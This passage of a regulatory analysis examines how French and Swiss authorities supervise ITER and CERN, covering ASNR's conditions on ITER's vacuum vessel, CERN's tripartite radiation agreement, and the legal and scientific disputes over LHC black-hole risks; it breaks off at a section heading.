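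ASNR's conditions are more convincing than its reasoning. Within twelve months, ITER must list the safety requirements for the vessel, based on recognised codes or standards. It must also explain how it will manage the change of rules, since manufacturers built much of the vessel under the old ones. Martinez had offered a quality programme that an inspection body would audit, but ASNR went further and required an approved outside body to check the manufacturing, installation and repair work directly. This requirement has a weakness, because the operator hires the outside body and decides what it checks and how often.

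A separate condition requires ITER to decide how large a flaw it can accept in the welds that will join the nine sectors, taking account of current practice and ruling out sudden rupture. The limit it chooses matters a great deal for the schedule. Every weld repair reheats the steel and may distort it, so a limit stricter than safety requires could make the vessel worse, but one that is too generous could leave a dangerous crack where nobody can reach it later.

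At least a year before the first experiments, ITER must also submit a plan for monitoring the vessel in service. Inspectors will be able to reach little of the vessel, so the plan has to identify accessible areas that can represent those they cannot reach. ASNR also asked how the gentler baking would affect safety, since it may clean the walls less well.

The vessel is still a safety component under French nuclear law, and ITER still needs consent to assemble it. However, ITER now proposes the detailed requirements and ASNR judges them, whereas the pressure rules previously supplied a ready-made set. This suits an unusual machine but requires more expertise from the regulator. The change may also delay the assembly application, since ITER has until about April 2027 to finish the list that must accompany it.

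### Are rules made for fission wrong for fusion?

The ITER Organization's *Key ruling on ITER vessel strengthens fit-for-purpose fusion regulatory approach* (2026) presents the old classification as a product of fission reactor practice. The ITER Organization's *38th ITER Council Meeting* (2026) reports that council members welcomed the time and money saved by the decision and hoped it would help shape standards for future fusion machines.

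Governments are now deciding how to regulate fusion machines. Nuclear News' *ITER vacuum vessel exempted from fission-based regulation* (2026) describes the British approach, which treats fusion like any other use of radioactive materials outside the nuclear industry. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has proposed rules meant to work for any fusion technology. According to Feore, the European Commission wants a full framework for commercial fusion by 2034, the year ITER is due to start up.

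Supporters of separate rules have a strong case on the physics. Much of fission regulation exists to prevent a runaway chain reaction, or a core that melts from its own heat after shutdown. Fusion cannot cause a runaway chain reaction, and it produces much less heat after shutdown. But ITER will hold kilograms of tritium and tonnes of activated steel. *Lessons learnt from ITER safety & licensing for DEMO* (2013) notes that ITER's main safety objectives are similar to those of any nuclear facility, with the further aim that no accident should require evacuating the public. It also suggests that later fusion power stations may face a stricter approach, because ITER is an experiment with a modest lifetime exposure.

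The European rules behind the vacuum vessel's classification were written for industrial pressure equipment in general, and a vessel full of hot water can burst whatever is happening inside it. The vessel is therefore not a very good example of a fission rule misapplied to fusion. The decision shows that the rules fitted ITER's design badly, but it does not show that fusion needs less regulation.

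### Has ITER regained the regulator's trust?

Barabaschi lists the "successful reestablishment of trust" with ASNR among the reforms that put the project back on course. The ITER Organization calls its dialogue with ASNR constructive and regular, and the council has praised the exchanges as transparent.

In its reports on ITER for 2024 and 2025, ASNR is civil and accepts the need for a new approach, but does not mention trust. In the report on 2025, it criticises ITER's unfinished safety reorganisation, records and handling of technical changes. ASNR also still makes surprise visits, including one on 19 February 2026 to look into a suspected fraud over a lifting plan, according to its inspection letter (ASNR, 2026). ITER had reported the suspected fraud over paint less than three months earlier.

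Relations have clearly improved since 2022, and ASNR has granted ITER an important exemption it wanted. So far ASNR seems to be adapting rather than giving in, because it attached real conditions to the exemption and has kept the hold point on assembly. It has yet to make the decisions that would set ITER back most. According to Barabaschi, ITER must submit two files to get permission to weld the sectors. It has submitted the one on radiation protection and the reactor's supports, the subjects of ASN's most serious objections in 2022. It planned to submit the other, on the vessel itself, in 2026.

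## How France and Switzerland supervise CERN without a licence

In France, a large particle accelerator normally needs a nuclear licence. GANIL, an accelerator laboratory in Caen, is a basic nuclear installation (BNI). To add an experimental building, it needed an amendment to its creation decree, and ASN supported the amendment in December 2024. CERN runs far more powerful machines, mostly under French soil, but has no creation decree. Because of its international status, CERN is not a BNI and does not come directly under ASN's authority, according to an opinion on radiation around the site by IRSN (2024), the institute that then advised ASN.

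International status cannot fully explain why CERN has no licence, because ITER has that status too and is a BNI. ITER's members accepted French licensing law when they chose a French site. CERN was already running accelerators in Geneva when France created the BNI class in 1963, and its members have never accepted a national licence.

Switzerland also licenses accelerators. *Radioprotection et surveillance de la radioactivité en Suisse*, from the Federal Office of Public Health (FOPH, or OFSP in French), lists those at research institutes among the office's high-risk sites. The office can withdraw a licence, order its holder to correct a fault, or open proceedings that may end in a fine. But ASNR describes CERN as "not directly subject" to either country's regulations. The two authorities have only the powers that CERN has agreed to by treaty.

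### One machine under two sets of rules

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is a 27-kilometre ring that crosses the French-Swiss border. Until 2011, the arrangements for supervising it were different on each side.

CERN signed an agreement on radiation protection with France in 1972 and another with Switzerland in 1993. A further agreement with France, in 2000, covered the safety of the LHC and of the Super Proton Synchrotron, the seven-kilometre accelerator that feeds it. In principle, a crew moving a radioactive magnet along the tunnel could begin the job under one framework and finish it under another. *Radiation protection and radiation safety*, a November 2010 article in CERN's staff bulletin, describes these separate frameworks as increasingly difficult to work with.

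### How French experts examined the LHC

The LHC nevertheless went through a review much like that of a French installation. Under the 2000 agreement, CERN sent ASN a safety report, operating rules, a waste study and an emergency plan, which ASN asked IRSN to analyse. Roy reported in 2007 that the process took more than two years, with regular meetings in Paris or at CERN and some 300 pages of faxed questions and answers. CERN had to submit the safety report a year before a final meeting, at which IRSN presented its findings and CERN could contest them.

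IRSN finished without making any formal recommendations, which Roy called a first for the institute. He asked whether CERN had conceded too much too easily, and concluded that it hadn't, because agreeing on safety is a good thing. CERN may have dealt with every serious objection during the two years of correspondence, or IRSN may have had no power to insist and accepted what it could get. Roy's account favours the first explanation, but he was on CERN's side in the discussions.

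ASN and IRSN then made regular visits to check the LHC against CERN's own safety report and operating rules. The Swiss authorities followed the review closely but relied on CERN and the French for information.

Roy maintained that the 2000 agreement made CERN and France equal partners rather than operator and regulator, though he admitted that the wording suggested otherwise. He also complained that people still asked too often what the requirements for a basic nuclear installation were. Those requirements were presumably the obvious starting point for the French experts, because they had no other standard for a machine of that size.

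In September 2008, a year after Roy's talk, a faulty electrical joint between two LHC magnets failed during a test. Tonnes of helium escaped into the tunnel, and the accident put the LHC out of action for about fourteen months. Nobody was hurt, and the LHC had run too briefly to have become very radioactive. The accident showed that a two-year review of documents can miss a faulty joint.

### Best practice instead of national law

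ASN and the FOPH negotiated the tripartite agreement with CERN in about 18 months. It replaced all three earlier agreements and covers every present and future CERN facility that uses ionising radiation. It does not address the separate dispute over whether the LHC's collisions could be dangerous. ASN's *France signs a tripartite agreement with CERN and Switzerland* (2010) describes it as the first common legal basis for the two countries' control of CERN.

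Article 1 sets the aim of applying best practice in radiation protection and safety, "taking into account" French and Swiss law, European directives and international standards. This is much weaker than ITER's duty to "observe" French law, because an organisation can take a law into account and still decide, for good reasons, not to follow it.

Article 2 partly makes up for this. Under Article 4, CERN writes its own rules, but it must submit them to the two authorities for "certification" (*homologation* in the French text). Each authority certifies a rule by recognising in writing that the rule gives guarantees equivalent to those of its own national regulations, so a certified rule should protect people as well as French law and Swiss law would. The authorities must also consider CERN's operating needs and interests, which gives them some room to be lenient.

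A new French safety rule binds ITER as soon as it applies to BNIs. For CERN, by contrast, the authorities inform the organisation of a change in national law, CERN rewrites its own rule, and the authorities decide whether to certify the revised rule.

Supervision without a licence can still have a large effect. In 2016 Forkel-Wirth and colleagues described CERN's preparations for a revised Swiss ordinance on when a material no longer counts as radioactive. For cobalt-60, a common product of activated steel, the limit was to fall from 1 becquerel (one decay per second) per gram to 0.1. CERN developed software and a measuring station that can work out an object's full radioactive content from its gamma rays alone. Nobody could have fined CERN for keeping the old limit, but Swiss recyclers and landfills have to follow Swiss law, so CERN would have had trouble getting rid of the material.

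### What CERN must submit, and when

An annex to the agreement lists the documents CERN must give its host states at each stage of a facility's life. At the design stage, CERN must provide an impact study and a preliminary safety file. Before it starts the machine, it must provide a full safety file and the operating rules. Once the machine is running and CERN has responded to the authorities' comments, it sends a final version. CERN must also send an updated file before any modification that significantly affects safety, and a new impact study before dismantling anything.

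The sequence resembles French licensing but has no hold points: CERN must submit the safety file before start-up, but the agreement does not require it to wait for certification. CERN must carry out the agreement in good faith, and starting a machine while the authorities still objected to its safety file would arguably breach that duty, but an arbitrator would have to infer this because the text does not say it. The agreement also defines certification only for CERN's rules, so it is unclear what certifying a safety file for a particular machine means.

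The hosts have a firmer say on some narrower matters.

| Matter | The hosts' role | Effect of a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| CERN's safety rules and safety files | Certify them | None stated |
| Methods for calculating radiation doses | Approve them | CERN must find another method |
| CERN's service for measuring staff doses | Accredit it | None stated |
| Import and export of radioactive materials | Issue permits under national law | The shipment cannot go ahead |
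| Disposal routes for radioactive waste | Approve them together with CERN | The waste stays on the site |
| Transport of radioactive materials by public road | Certify CERN's transport rule | CERN cannot rely on the rule |

Most of these powers concern things that cross CERN's boundary. At ITER, France could prevent the most hazardous experiments by keeping tritium off the site. An accelerator needs no radioactive fuel, because it produces radiation from ordinary protons and electricity. CERN buys most of its electricity from France, but a safety regulator could not arrange to cut off the supply, and doing so would cause a diplomatic crisis.

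### Meetings, visits and incidents

The three parties meet at least twice a year, and any of them can call a meeting. CERN provides the secretariat, which convenes and prepares the meetings and drafts the minutes. The authorities must approve the minutes, which are the formal record of the parties' decisions. The authorities can make observations and requests, and CERN "shall respond" to them, though its response could be a refusal.

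The authorities propose dates and themes for the year's visits, and all three parties settle the programme at a meeting. The authorities can bring their own experts, and they write a follow-up letter after each visit. The agreement allows additional visits "if circumstances so dictate" but does not specify who decides this. It does not provide for unannounced inspections, which ITER accepted in 2007, or require anyone to publish the letters.

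CERN must report any significant event to both authorities at once, using the International Nuclear Event Scale, which runs from 0 (a deviation with no safety significance) to 7 (a disaster such as Chernobyl). As at ITER, the regulators depend on the operator to notice that something has gone wrong.

A separate agreement covers rescue work. CERN's *Reinforcing cooperation between the emergency services* (2016) reports that the three parties signed it in December 2016 to replace individual arrangements with Geneva and the neighbouring French department of Ain. The emergency services of both countries can now work on the site under one framework, and were to begin by planning together for major accidents.

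### Whether the hosts can stop a machine

Neither ASNR nor the FOPH can order CERN to switch off a machine. Under Article 10, each government keeps the right to take appropriate measures for its own security, "which may include requesting CERN to suspend the operation of its Facilities". The French text uses *demande*, which also means a request. The words "may include" leave room for stronger measures, but the agreement names none, and officials would still need CERN's consent to enter.

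Suppose the authorities concluded that the shielding above a beam line was too thin, and CERN disagreed. They could ask for more shielding and refuse to certify the safety file. If talks failed, they would have to take the matter to the president of CERN's council, who could try to mediate or refer it to the council. The dispute would go to a single arbitrator only after that step, under the Permanent Court of Arbitration's rules for disputes between states and international organisations. The agreement does not oblige CERN to stop the beam in the meantime, whereas at ITER a French order would stay in force during a dispute.

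CERN's dispute procedure is better than ITER's in one respect. The parties have already agreed on the type of tribunal and its rules, so neither can stall by refusing to negotiate a procedure. But arbitration usually takes at least months, so it is of little use against an immediate danger.

This weakness is less serious than it would be at a reactor, because CERN's operators can stop a beam, and the prompt radiation with it, in a fraction of a second. The equipment that stays radioactive is mostly solid metal in a tunnel. If CERN accepted a request to suspend operation, most of the danger to people outside would end at once.

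### CERN's own safety unit

The authorities visit so rarely that CERN does most of the checking itself. The Occupational Health and Safety and Environmental Protection (HSE) unit is CERN's main safety authority. The radiation protection group drafts the radiation rules, analyses risks, authorises work and measures doses. Forkel-Wirth and colleagues counted about 11,000 radiation checks a year while beams were running and 20,000 in a long shutdown.

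They called it a "privilege" that CERN could write its own rules, within limits set by European directives and the laws of the two hosts. CERN sometimes uses this privilege to set stricter limits. It has capped the dose any member of the public may receive from its activities at 0.3 mSv a year, while the hosts' limit for all regulated sources together is 1 mSv. CERN's *Environment Report 2023–2024* also states that where CERN has no rule of its own, French or Swiss law applies, depending on the location. This is a much weaker claim to independence than Roy's view that national laws are not applicable.

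CERN plans every job in a radiation area to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, and a special committee reviews the jobs with the highest expected doses. The director of accelerators chaired this committee in 2014 and 2016. His authority to postpone or redesign a repair was useful, but he was also responsible for getting the machines running again, which is a familiar weakness of internal supervision. The host authorities certify the rules the committee works under, but its decisions do not need their approval.

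### What the authorities have found

ASN and the FOPH made two joint visits a year from 2023 to 2025. In 2023 they looked at highly radioactive sources and transport, according to ASN. In 2024 they covered worker protection, and periodic inspections and tests. In 2025 they covered the systems that control access to radiation areas, and emergency management, including an exercise. In its annual reports, the French regulator described practices as "satisfactory" for all six visits.

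This is encouraging, but an outsider can learn very little from it. ASNR inspected ITER five times in 2025, and its public letters describe problems such as a missing measurement and a suspected fraud over paint. The summaries for CERN list no defects or requests. The inspectors may have found nothing worth reporting, or a regulator without enforcement powers may prefer to avoid public criticism.

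IRSN's opinion of March 2024 shows more clearly how closely the French side examines CERN's work. ASN had asked IRSN to review how CERN calculates the dose its neighbours receive from stray radiation (the neutrons, photons and muons that get through the shielding). CERN simulates the particles from each new facility, then compares the results with readings from about 40 monitoring stations around its sites. It calculates doses for nearly 80 groups of local people, including one-year-olds and ten-year-olds, assuming that they never leave the area and that their houses give no protection.

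IRSN found the method satisfactory but identified a small gap. CERN had calculated doses for places where people live, work or gather. IRSN pointed out that residents might also regularly walk or run along the fence, where radiation could be higher, and told ASN that CERN should include them in its calculations.

However, CERN reports that the host authorities endorsed its models of public doses in April 2023, eleven months before IRSN gave this opinion. The endorsement may have covered only the releases into air and streams, which IRSN had reviewed in 2021. If it covered more than that, the authorities approved the method before their own experts had finished examining it.

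### Doses and accidents

According to CERN, nobody living nearby received more than 0.01 mSv from its activities in 2024. Natural radiation delivers roughly that dose in a day or two. CERN operated 131 environmental monitoring stations that year, 35 of them for stray radiation, and sent the authorities quarterly reports. ASNR and the FOPH also keep their own measuring devices on the site, so they do not rely only on CERN's data.

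Doses to workers are low too. CERN's *Les Rencontres Internationales de la Radioprotection* (2014) puts the total dose for 2013, the first year of a long shutdown, at 628 mSv among 8,449 monitored people, an average of about 0.07 mSv each. One worker received between 5 and 6 mSv in 2005, the highest individual dose between 2005 and 2015 but still well below the legal limit. CERN's dosimetry service, which the host authorities accredit, measures the doses and sends the results to the French and Swiss national dose registers.

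CERN's *Visite CDSE-LAB* (2024) lists the situations its crisis managers dealt with between December 2018 and November 2023, and none of them was radiological. They included a power cut that made the LHC lose some of its helium, a fire on a building site, the pandemic, a false pollution alarm and a computer network failure.

Ordinary accidents are a bigger danger to people who work at CERN. In 2025, CERN had 56 accidents that led to time off work, 36 of them among contractors, according to its *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026). Contractors had six times as many of these accidents per hour worked as CERN's employees. A different tripartite agreement determines which country's law applies to contractors on the site.

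### Where the radioactive waste goes

CERN has no repository of its own, so Article 7 requires France and Switzerland to dispose of its radioactive waste. They must share the waste fairly, according to its quantity, radioactivity and toxicity. CERN looks for the best technical and economic route for each type. Since 2022 the parties have tracked the split by volume, radiotoxicity and cost.

Broadly, short-lived waste of low and intermediate activity goes to a surface repository in the Aube, in north-eastern France. Waste that is too active or too long-lived for that repository goes to Switzerland (CERN, 2024). Switzerland also allows CERN to recycle material whose radioactivity has fallen below the legal limit. CERN's *Waste* lists 506 tonnes disposed of in 2023 and 217 tonnes in 2024.

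National rules bind CERN most tightly when it disposes of radioactive waste. France's waste agency, Andra, can decline the waste, and CERN's immunity does not prevent this. About 90% of CERN's low- and intermediate-level waste by volume is metal. In 2022 CERN had 19 cubic metres of it melted down to a tenth of that volume, and Andra took the ingots in June 2023. For bulky pieces that cannot be melted, CERN had to take a new process through four stages of approval at Andra before it could send a trial batch of 15 cubic metres.

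### The high-luminosity upgrade and the next collider

CERN is now rebuilding parts of the LHC to produce about five times as many collisions as the original design allowed, which will increase activation. Major installation work was due to begin in July 2026, and the upgraded machine should run from 2030 to 2041. CERN aims to keep public doses below 0.02 mSv a year in the period up to 2030. It correctly describes this impact as negligible, but the goal would allow doses to double from their present level.

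The more immediate concern is the long shutdown, when thousands of people work close to activated equipment. Far more workers received a dose of at least 1 mSv during the long shutdown in 2014 than in 2015. CERN spent much of 2025 preparing, with training exercises, virtual reality and new procedures for dismantling old targets and beam dumps. ASNR's brief account of CERN in 2025 does not mention the upgrade, but that year's visits covered access to radiation areas and emergency response, which both matter a great deal in a shutdown.

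A much larger project, the Future Circular Collider, may follow. It would occupy a new tunnel about 91 kilometres long under France and Switzerland. CERN delivered the feasibility study in March 2025, and the council approved further preparation. That year CERN also developed a safety concept for the collider, completed a first environmental survey on the French side, and held information sessions in towns in both countries before a public debate.

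### Whether the arrangement depends on goodwill

CERN's lawyers and engineers think the agreement works because the parties can design rules together. In the environment report, Stefan Roesler, who heads the radiation protection group, cites a quick method that CERN invented and the hosts approved for checking equipment that probably never became radioactive. It greatly reduces the time needed to sort the many components that come out of the tunnels during a shutdown. Angela Goehring-Crinon, the safety unit's legal adviser, points to a special way of classifying CERN's radioactive cargo for transport, and to each host's willingness to recognise the other's permits. ASN's *Protection against ionising radiation and the safety of CERN's facilities* (2011) states that the agreement allows both authorities to carry out their monitoring duties in full.

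All these people either helped make the agreement or work under it, but the dose records support them. Two separate national licences for one ring would probably have been worse, because French and Swiss officials could have given contradictory orders about the same beam.

The argument against this arrangement is that no one has seen it tested by a serious dispute. No public record shows the authorities refusing to certify a safety file, asking CERN to suspend a machine or going to arbitration. Low doses over at least twelve years show that CERN is careful and that accelerators tolerate mistakes fairly well, but not that the authorities could make CERN change its ways if it were careless. ASN's power over ITER was also untested until January 2022, but it was at least written down, and when ASN used it, ITER left the vessel sectors unwelded.

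CERN perhaps cooperates out of need as well as goodwill. Its hosts take its waste, let its lorries use their roads, and would have to agree to a new tunnel under dozens of towns. If CERN ignored a serious safety request, it could expect trouble with all of these. That pressure is strongest while CERN is planning a collider and weakest once the collider has been built and paid for. It comes as much from ministries, which may want other things from CERN, as from the safety authorities.

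France and Switzerland could not easily gain more power by threatening to leave the agreement. Any party can withdraw with three years' notice, but the 2010 text abolished the earlier agreements. A host that left would therefore keep its general right to protect its own security but lose the visits, the safety files and the certification of CERN's rules.

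## A feared hazard outside the radiation authorities' remit

Before the LHC first ran in September 2008, some people feared that its collisions might destroy the Earth. French and Swiss authorities supervised CERN's radiation safety, but neither was responsible for judging whether this fear was justified, and their 2010 agreement with CERN did not change that. The physics case for the LHC's safety is strong, but it came largely from physicists whom CERN employed or appointed, and nobody outside CERN had both a duty to check it and the power to act on the result.

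### What people feared

When two protons collide in the LHC, they release about as much energy as two colliding mosquitoes, but in a space far smaller than an atom. Under Einstein's theory of gravity, this is much too little energy to make a black hole. Some theories propose, however, that space has extra dimensions and that gravity is far stronger at very short distances, in which case the LHC might produce microscopic black holes. Physicists expect these to vanish almost instantly by giving off particles, known as Hawking radiation, but nobody has observed this directly. Critics asked what would happen if a black hole did not vanish but settled inside the Earth and grew.

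The other main fear concerned strange matter, which would contain a third, heavier kind of quark in addition to the up and down quarks that make up atomic nuclei. If a small lump of it (a "strangelet") were stable and negatively charged, it could attract ordinary nuclei and convert them into strange matter, and might eventually convert the whole planet. Most theorists think strangelets, if they exist at all, decay within about a nanosecond.

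### Who assessed the risk

CERN's management asked a panel of physicists to study the risk, and in 2003 the panel reported that it had found no basis for any conceivable threat. Before the LHC started, management commissioned an update. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) reached the same conclusion. Four of its five authors worked in CERN's theory division and the fifth at a Russian institute. CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, which advises its council, then reviewed and endorsed the report.

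For black holes, the report relied on a longer study, *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano 2008). Giddings worked at a university in California, but Mangano worked at CERN and had written the report with four others, whom he and Giddings thank in the study for their help. The report and its main supporting study were therefore not independent checks on each other, though this doesn't make the physics wrong.

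### The argument from cosmic rays

The main argument for safety is that collisions at least as energetic as the LHC's already happen naturally, because cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, constantly strike the Earth. A cosmic-ray proton hitting a stationary proton needs an energy of about 10¹⁷ electronvolts to match an LHC collision, and the most energetic cosmic rays reach about 10²⁰.

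Ellis and colleagues calculated that more than 3 × 10²² of these particles have hit the Earth, based on the measured rate of such impacts, the Earth's area and its age of 4.5 billion years. About 10¹⁷ collisions were expected in each of the LHC's two largest detectors over the detector's lifetime. The equivalent of the LHC's whole programme has therefore already taken place about 100,000 times on the Earth and about a billion times on the Sun.

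The same argument applies to the fear that a collision might create a bubble of a different kind of vacuum that would spread through the universe. If LHC collisions could do this, cosmic rays would have done it billions of years ago.

For strangelets, the Moon is a better comparison because it has no atmosphere to shield it. Cosmic rays include many iron nuclei, and iron is also common in the Moon's surface, so heavy nuclei have been colliding there for billions of years. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, written for an earlier American collider, used the Moon's survival as evidence that such collisions are harmless. Results from that collider later strengthened the case by showing that colliding nuclei behave like a furnace at about 1.6 trillion degrees. Ellis and colleagues compared the chance of making a strangelet there to that of making an ice cube in a furnace.

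### Why speed matters

The cosmic-ray argument has a weak point, which is that the LHC could create slower particles than cosmic rays do. The LHC's beams meet head-on, so a new particle might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it. Similarly, when two identical cars crash head-on at the same speed, the wreckage stays roughly where they met. A cosmic ray hits a target at rest, and whatever it creates keeps moving at nearly the speed of light, much as a lorry that hits a parked car carries the wreckage along with it. A black hole made this way could cross the Earth in a twentieth of a second and escape, so the Earth's survival would be little evidence of what a slow black hole might do.

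Giddings and Mangano first considered black holes with an electric charge, which would lose energy as they passed through matter. The Earth could stop the lighter ones and the Sun the heavier ones, so the survival of both is good evidence that charged black holes are harmless. A neutral black hole would interact only through gravity and could escape from either the Earth or the Sun. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which a microscopic black hole would be both neutral and stable, because the process that removes its charge depends on much the same physics as Hawking radiation. They assumed such a black hole could exist anyway and looked for denser objects that would stop it.

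A white dwarf is the remnant of a burnt-out star, with roughly the mass of the Sun in a ball about the size of the Earth. Giddings and Mangano calculated how quickly a black hole would grow inside the Earth and inside a white dwarf, using the fastest plausible growth for the Earth and the slowest for the star. The growth rate depends on the distance at which gravity changes from its strong short-range form to its familiar one. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole would take longer than the Sun's natural lifetime to seriously harm the Earth. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers know to be more than a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so at least one of the arguments applies at any distance.

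This answer seems convincing because it holds even if Hawking radiation does not exist, and because Giddings and Mangano assumed the worst case where the cosmic-ray data were uncertain. Neutron stars, which are even denser, provide a further but less certain check.

### The lawsuits

Opponents of the LHC went to court in the United States and Europe. In March 2008, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued CERN and several US government bodies, arguing that American law required an environmental impact statement before the LHC could run. That law applies only to a "major Federal action", and the US District Court for the District of Hawaii held in *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008) that the American role was too small to qualify. The United States had paid 531 million dollars, less than a tenth of the construction cost, and had no vote on CERN's council. The court therefore found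 that it had no jurisdiction, and added that the debate belonged in the political process.

Wagner appealed and lost in August 2010, by which time the LHC was running. The Ninth Circuit found in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010) that he had no standing to sue, because a speculative fear of future harm is not an injury. Even if he had won, the ruling would not have affected CERN, which he had never properly served with the complaint and was not a party to the case. CERN did not need to rely on immunity. The Swiss embassy had written to the district court that CERN disputed the court's jurisdiction because of how the complaint had been delivered.

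Opponents also applied to the European Court of Human Rights in 2008. *Der Weltuntergang juristisch*, a short German physics news item, mentions the complaint, but little else about it is public. The LHC started that September despite the complaint, and the court does not appear to have published a reasoned judgment. Jurisdiction would have been a problem there too, because the court hears complaints against states that have joined the European Convention on Human Rights, which CERN has not. The applicants could at most have complained about what CERN's member states did or failed to do.

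The German case came closest to addressing the feared hazard itself. A German citizen living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from CERN, feared that the Earth might have less than five years left. CERN is immune from the German courts, so she sued Germany. She wanted the government to use its position on CERN's council to seek to limit the LHC's energy to a level that older accelerators had already reached. The lower courts ruled against her, and in BVerfG (2010) Germany's Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear her complaint.

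The court held that the greater the possible harm, the less likely it has to be before the state must act, and that scientists must be able to rule out an apocalyptic accident for practical purposes. But it also held that weighing the science is the government's job. Judges may check that the government has considered all tenable findings, but they cannot settle a scientific dispute themselves.

The complaint failed because the complainant had not made a coherent case that the danger existed. Some of the ideas she relied on were unpublished and not worked out even in outline. The court held that the size of the feared disaster did not excuse this, since otherwise anyone could stop a research project by inventing a catastrophe it might cause. The court left open whether Germany has to protect its citizens from an international organisation it belongs to. That was probably the most important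 question in the case for anyone who fears harm from such an organisation.

### Could a court have judged the risk?

*The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009), by a law professor, argues that courts should be able to deal with such cases. A judge asked to halt an activity normally weighs the possible harm and its probability against the losses from stopping it. If the harm is the end of the world, even a minute probability can outweigh everything else, and the calculation stops being useful. Expert witnesses do not solve the problem, because those who understand the physics may depend on the machine for their careers or fear it themselves.

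Johnson proposed that judges examine how the safety assessment was produced. They would consider whether its theoretical basis or the scientific work might be faulty, whether people had been credulous or neglectful, and whether bias or outside influence might have affected the result. A judge could do some of this without understanding quantum gravity, for example by finding out who had appointed the authors and whether anyone independent had repeated their calculations.

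The German court's reasoning suggests one reply, that judges have no good standard for replacing a responsible expert assessment with their own. Another is that biased people can be right. CERN's staff wanted the LHC to run, but they published their calculations, so any physicist could check them. Evidence of bias is therefore a better reason for ordering a second assessment than for banning the experiment. Johnson's method also works only if a court can hear the claim, and he acknowledged that jurisdictional obstacles had kept every lawsuit from a ruling on the merits.

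### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, made a more general criticism. A safety report gives the probability of a disaster on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Anyone deciding whether to go ahead also needs to allow for the chance that it is not. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then:

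P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that its argument is flawed and, if it is, one chance in a thousand of disaster. The case where the argument is sound contributes 10⁻⁹ × 0.999, or just under one in a billion. The case where it is flawed contributes 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

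One in a thousand is not an extravagant guess for serious errors. An analysis of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Collider safety has an example of its own. Some of the early arguments relied on the Earth's survival, but nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had not survived, so its survival is weaker evidence than it seems. The American collider had been running for five years when two researchers pointed this out. Their corrected estimate still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. (The white dwarf argument avoids this problem, since people on the Earth could have seen that distant stars were missing.)

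The criticism also applies to even smaller numbers. Physicists have not published odds for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned a probability of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. A probability that small is almost useless as a guide to the real risk, because the chance of an error somewhere in the argument is much larger.

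Ord and colleagues addressed the objection that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil won't end the world. They replied that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do so, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers a similar objection about AI by saying that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny.

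An error could also mean that the true risk is lower, but an estimate already close to zero has hardly any room to fall. Ord and colleagues also applied the argument to themselves. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong, the remaining 10% chance that they were right would raise an estimate of one in a billion to about one in ten million.

"Probing the Improbable" concluded that CERN's 2008 safety report should not be the final word. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, a one-in-a-million risk of killing everyone means 6,500 expected deaths, without counting future generations. No regulator would normally accept that for a physics experiment.

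Their formula is correct, but the result depends heavily on the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, which they admitted nobody really knows. For the LHC, that chance is probably far below one in a thousand. Even if the white dwarf calculation were wrong, a disaster would still require extra dimensions of the right form and a black hole that was stable, neutral, slow-moving and quick to grow.

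Adding a second independent argument also lowers the estimated risk. If each argument has one chance in a thousand of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the chance of disaster in that case is still one in a thousand, the expected deaths fall from 6,500 to about six or seven. Ord and colleagues praised Giddings and Mangano for combining several arguments in this way, though the arguments about Hawking radiation and electric charge are not fully independent, because they rest on similar physics.

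### Who was entitled to judge?

Even if everyone had agreed on the probability of a catastrophe, someone would still have had to decide whether it was acceptable. The law sets dose limits for radiation and regulators check them, but no regulator had set a limit for the risk of ending the world. The nearest thing to an official standard was the German court's requirement that science rule out such a disaster for practical purposes, which bound Germany but not CERN.

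CERN's council could have made the decision, and most of its decisions need only a simple majority. But its members had paid for the LHC and wanted results from it. The 20 member states were all European, while the feared harm would have reached everyone. A government in Africa or South America had no vote, no right to see the safety file and no court where it could sue.

Giving the question to the French or Swiss regulator would have solved only part of the problem. A radiation regulator would have needed outside experts on quantum gravity and particle physics, many of whom might have had ties to CERN, which said that half the world's particle physicists came to it for their research. A host-state regulator also answers to its own public, which might be more cautious than the public in other countries, or more eager to keep a prestigious laboratory.

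In practice, governments relied largely on CERN's own safety assessments. In the Hawaii case, an official of the US Department of Energy attached CERN's 2008 report to his statement as evidence that the LHC was safe. A later German ruling, described in Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says*, also relied on CERN's reports of 2003 and 2008. At least one separate assessment, Lübbert's *Das LHC-Projekt am CERN* (2008), examined the black-hole question for the German parliament's research service, but a parliamentary paper could not delay the LHC.

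Ord and colleagues suggested a better procedure, in which one team assesses the risk, a second tries to show that the danger is real, and the two repeatedly criticise each other's work. They also wanted experts from outside physics to help judge how reliable the argument was and how much risk was acceptable. CERN's council could have commissioned such a review without giving up any immunity. The review need not have delayed the science much, since Giddings and Mangano had finished their study in nine months, less time than the LHC was out of action after its magnet accident.

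## What makes a host-state regulator independent and effective

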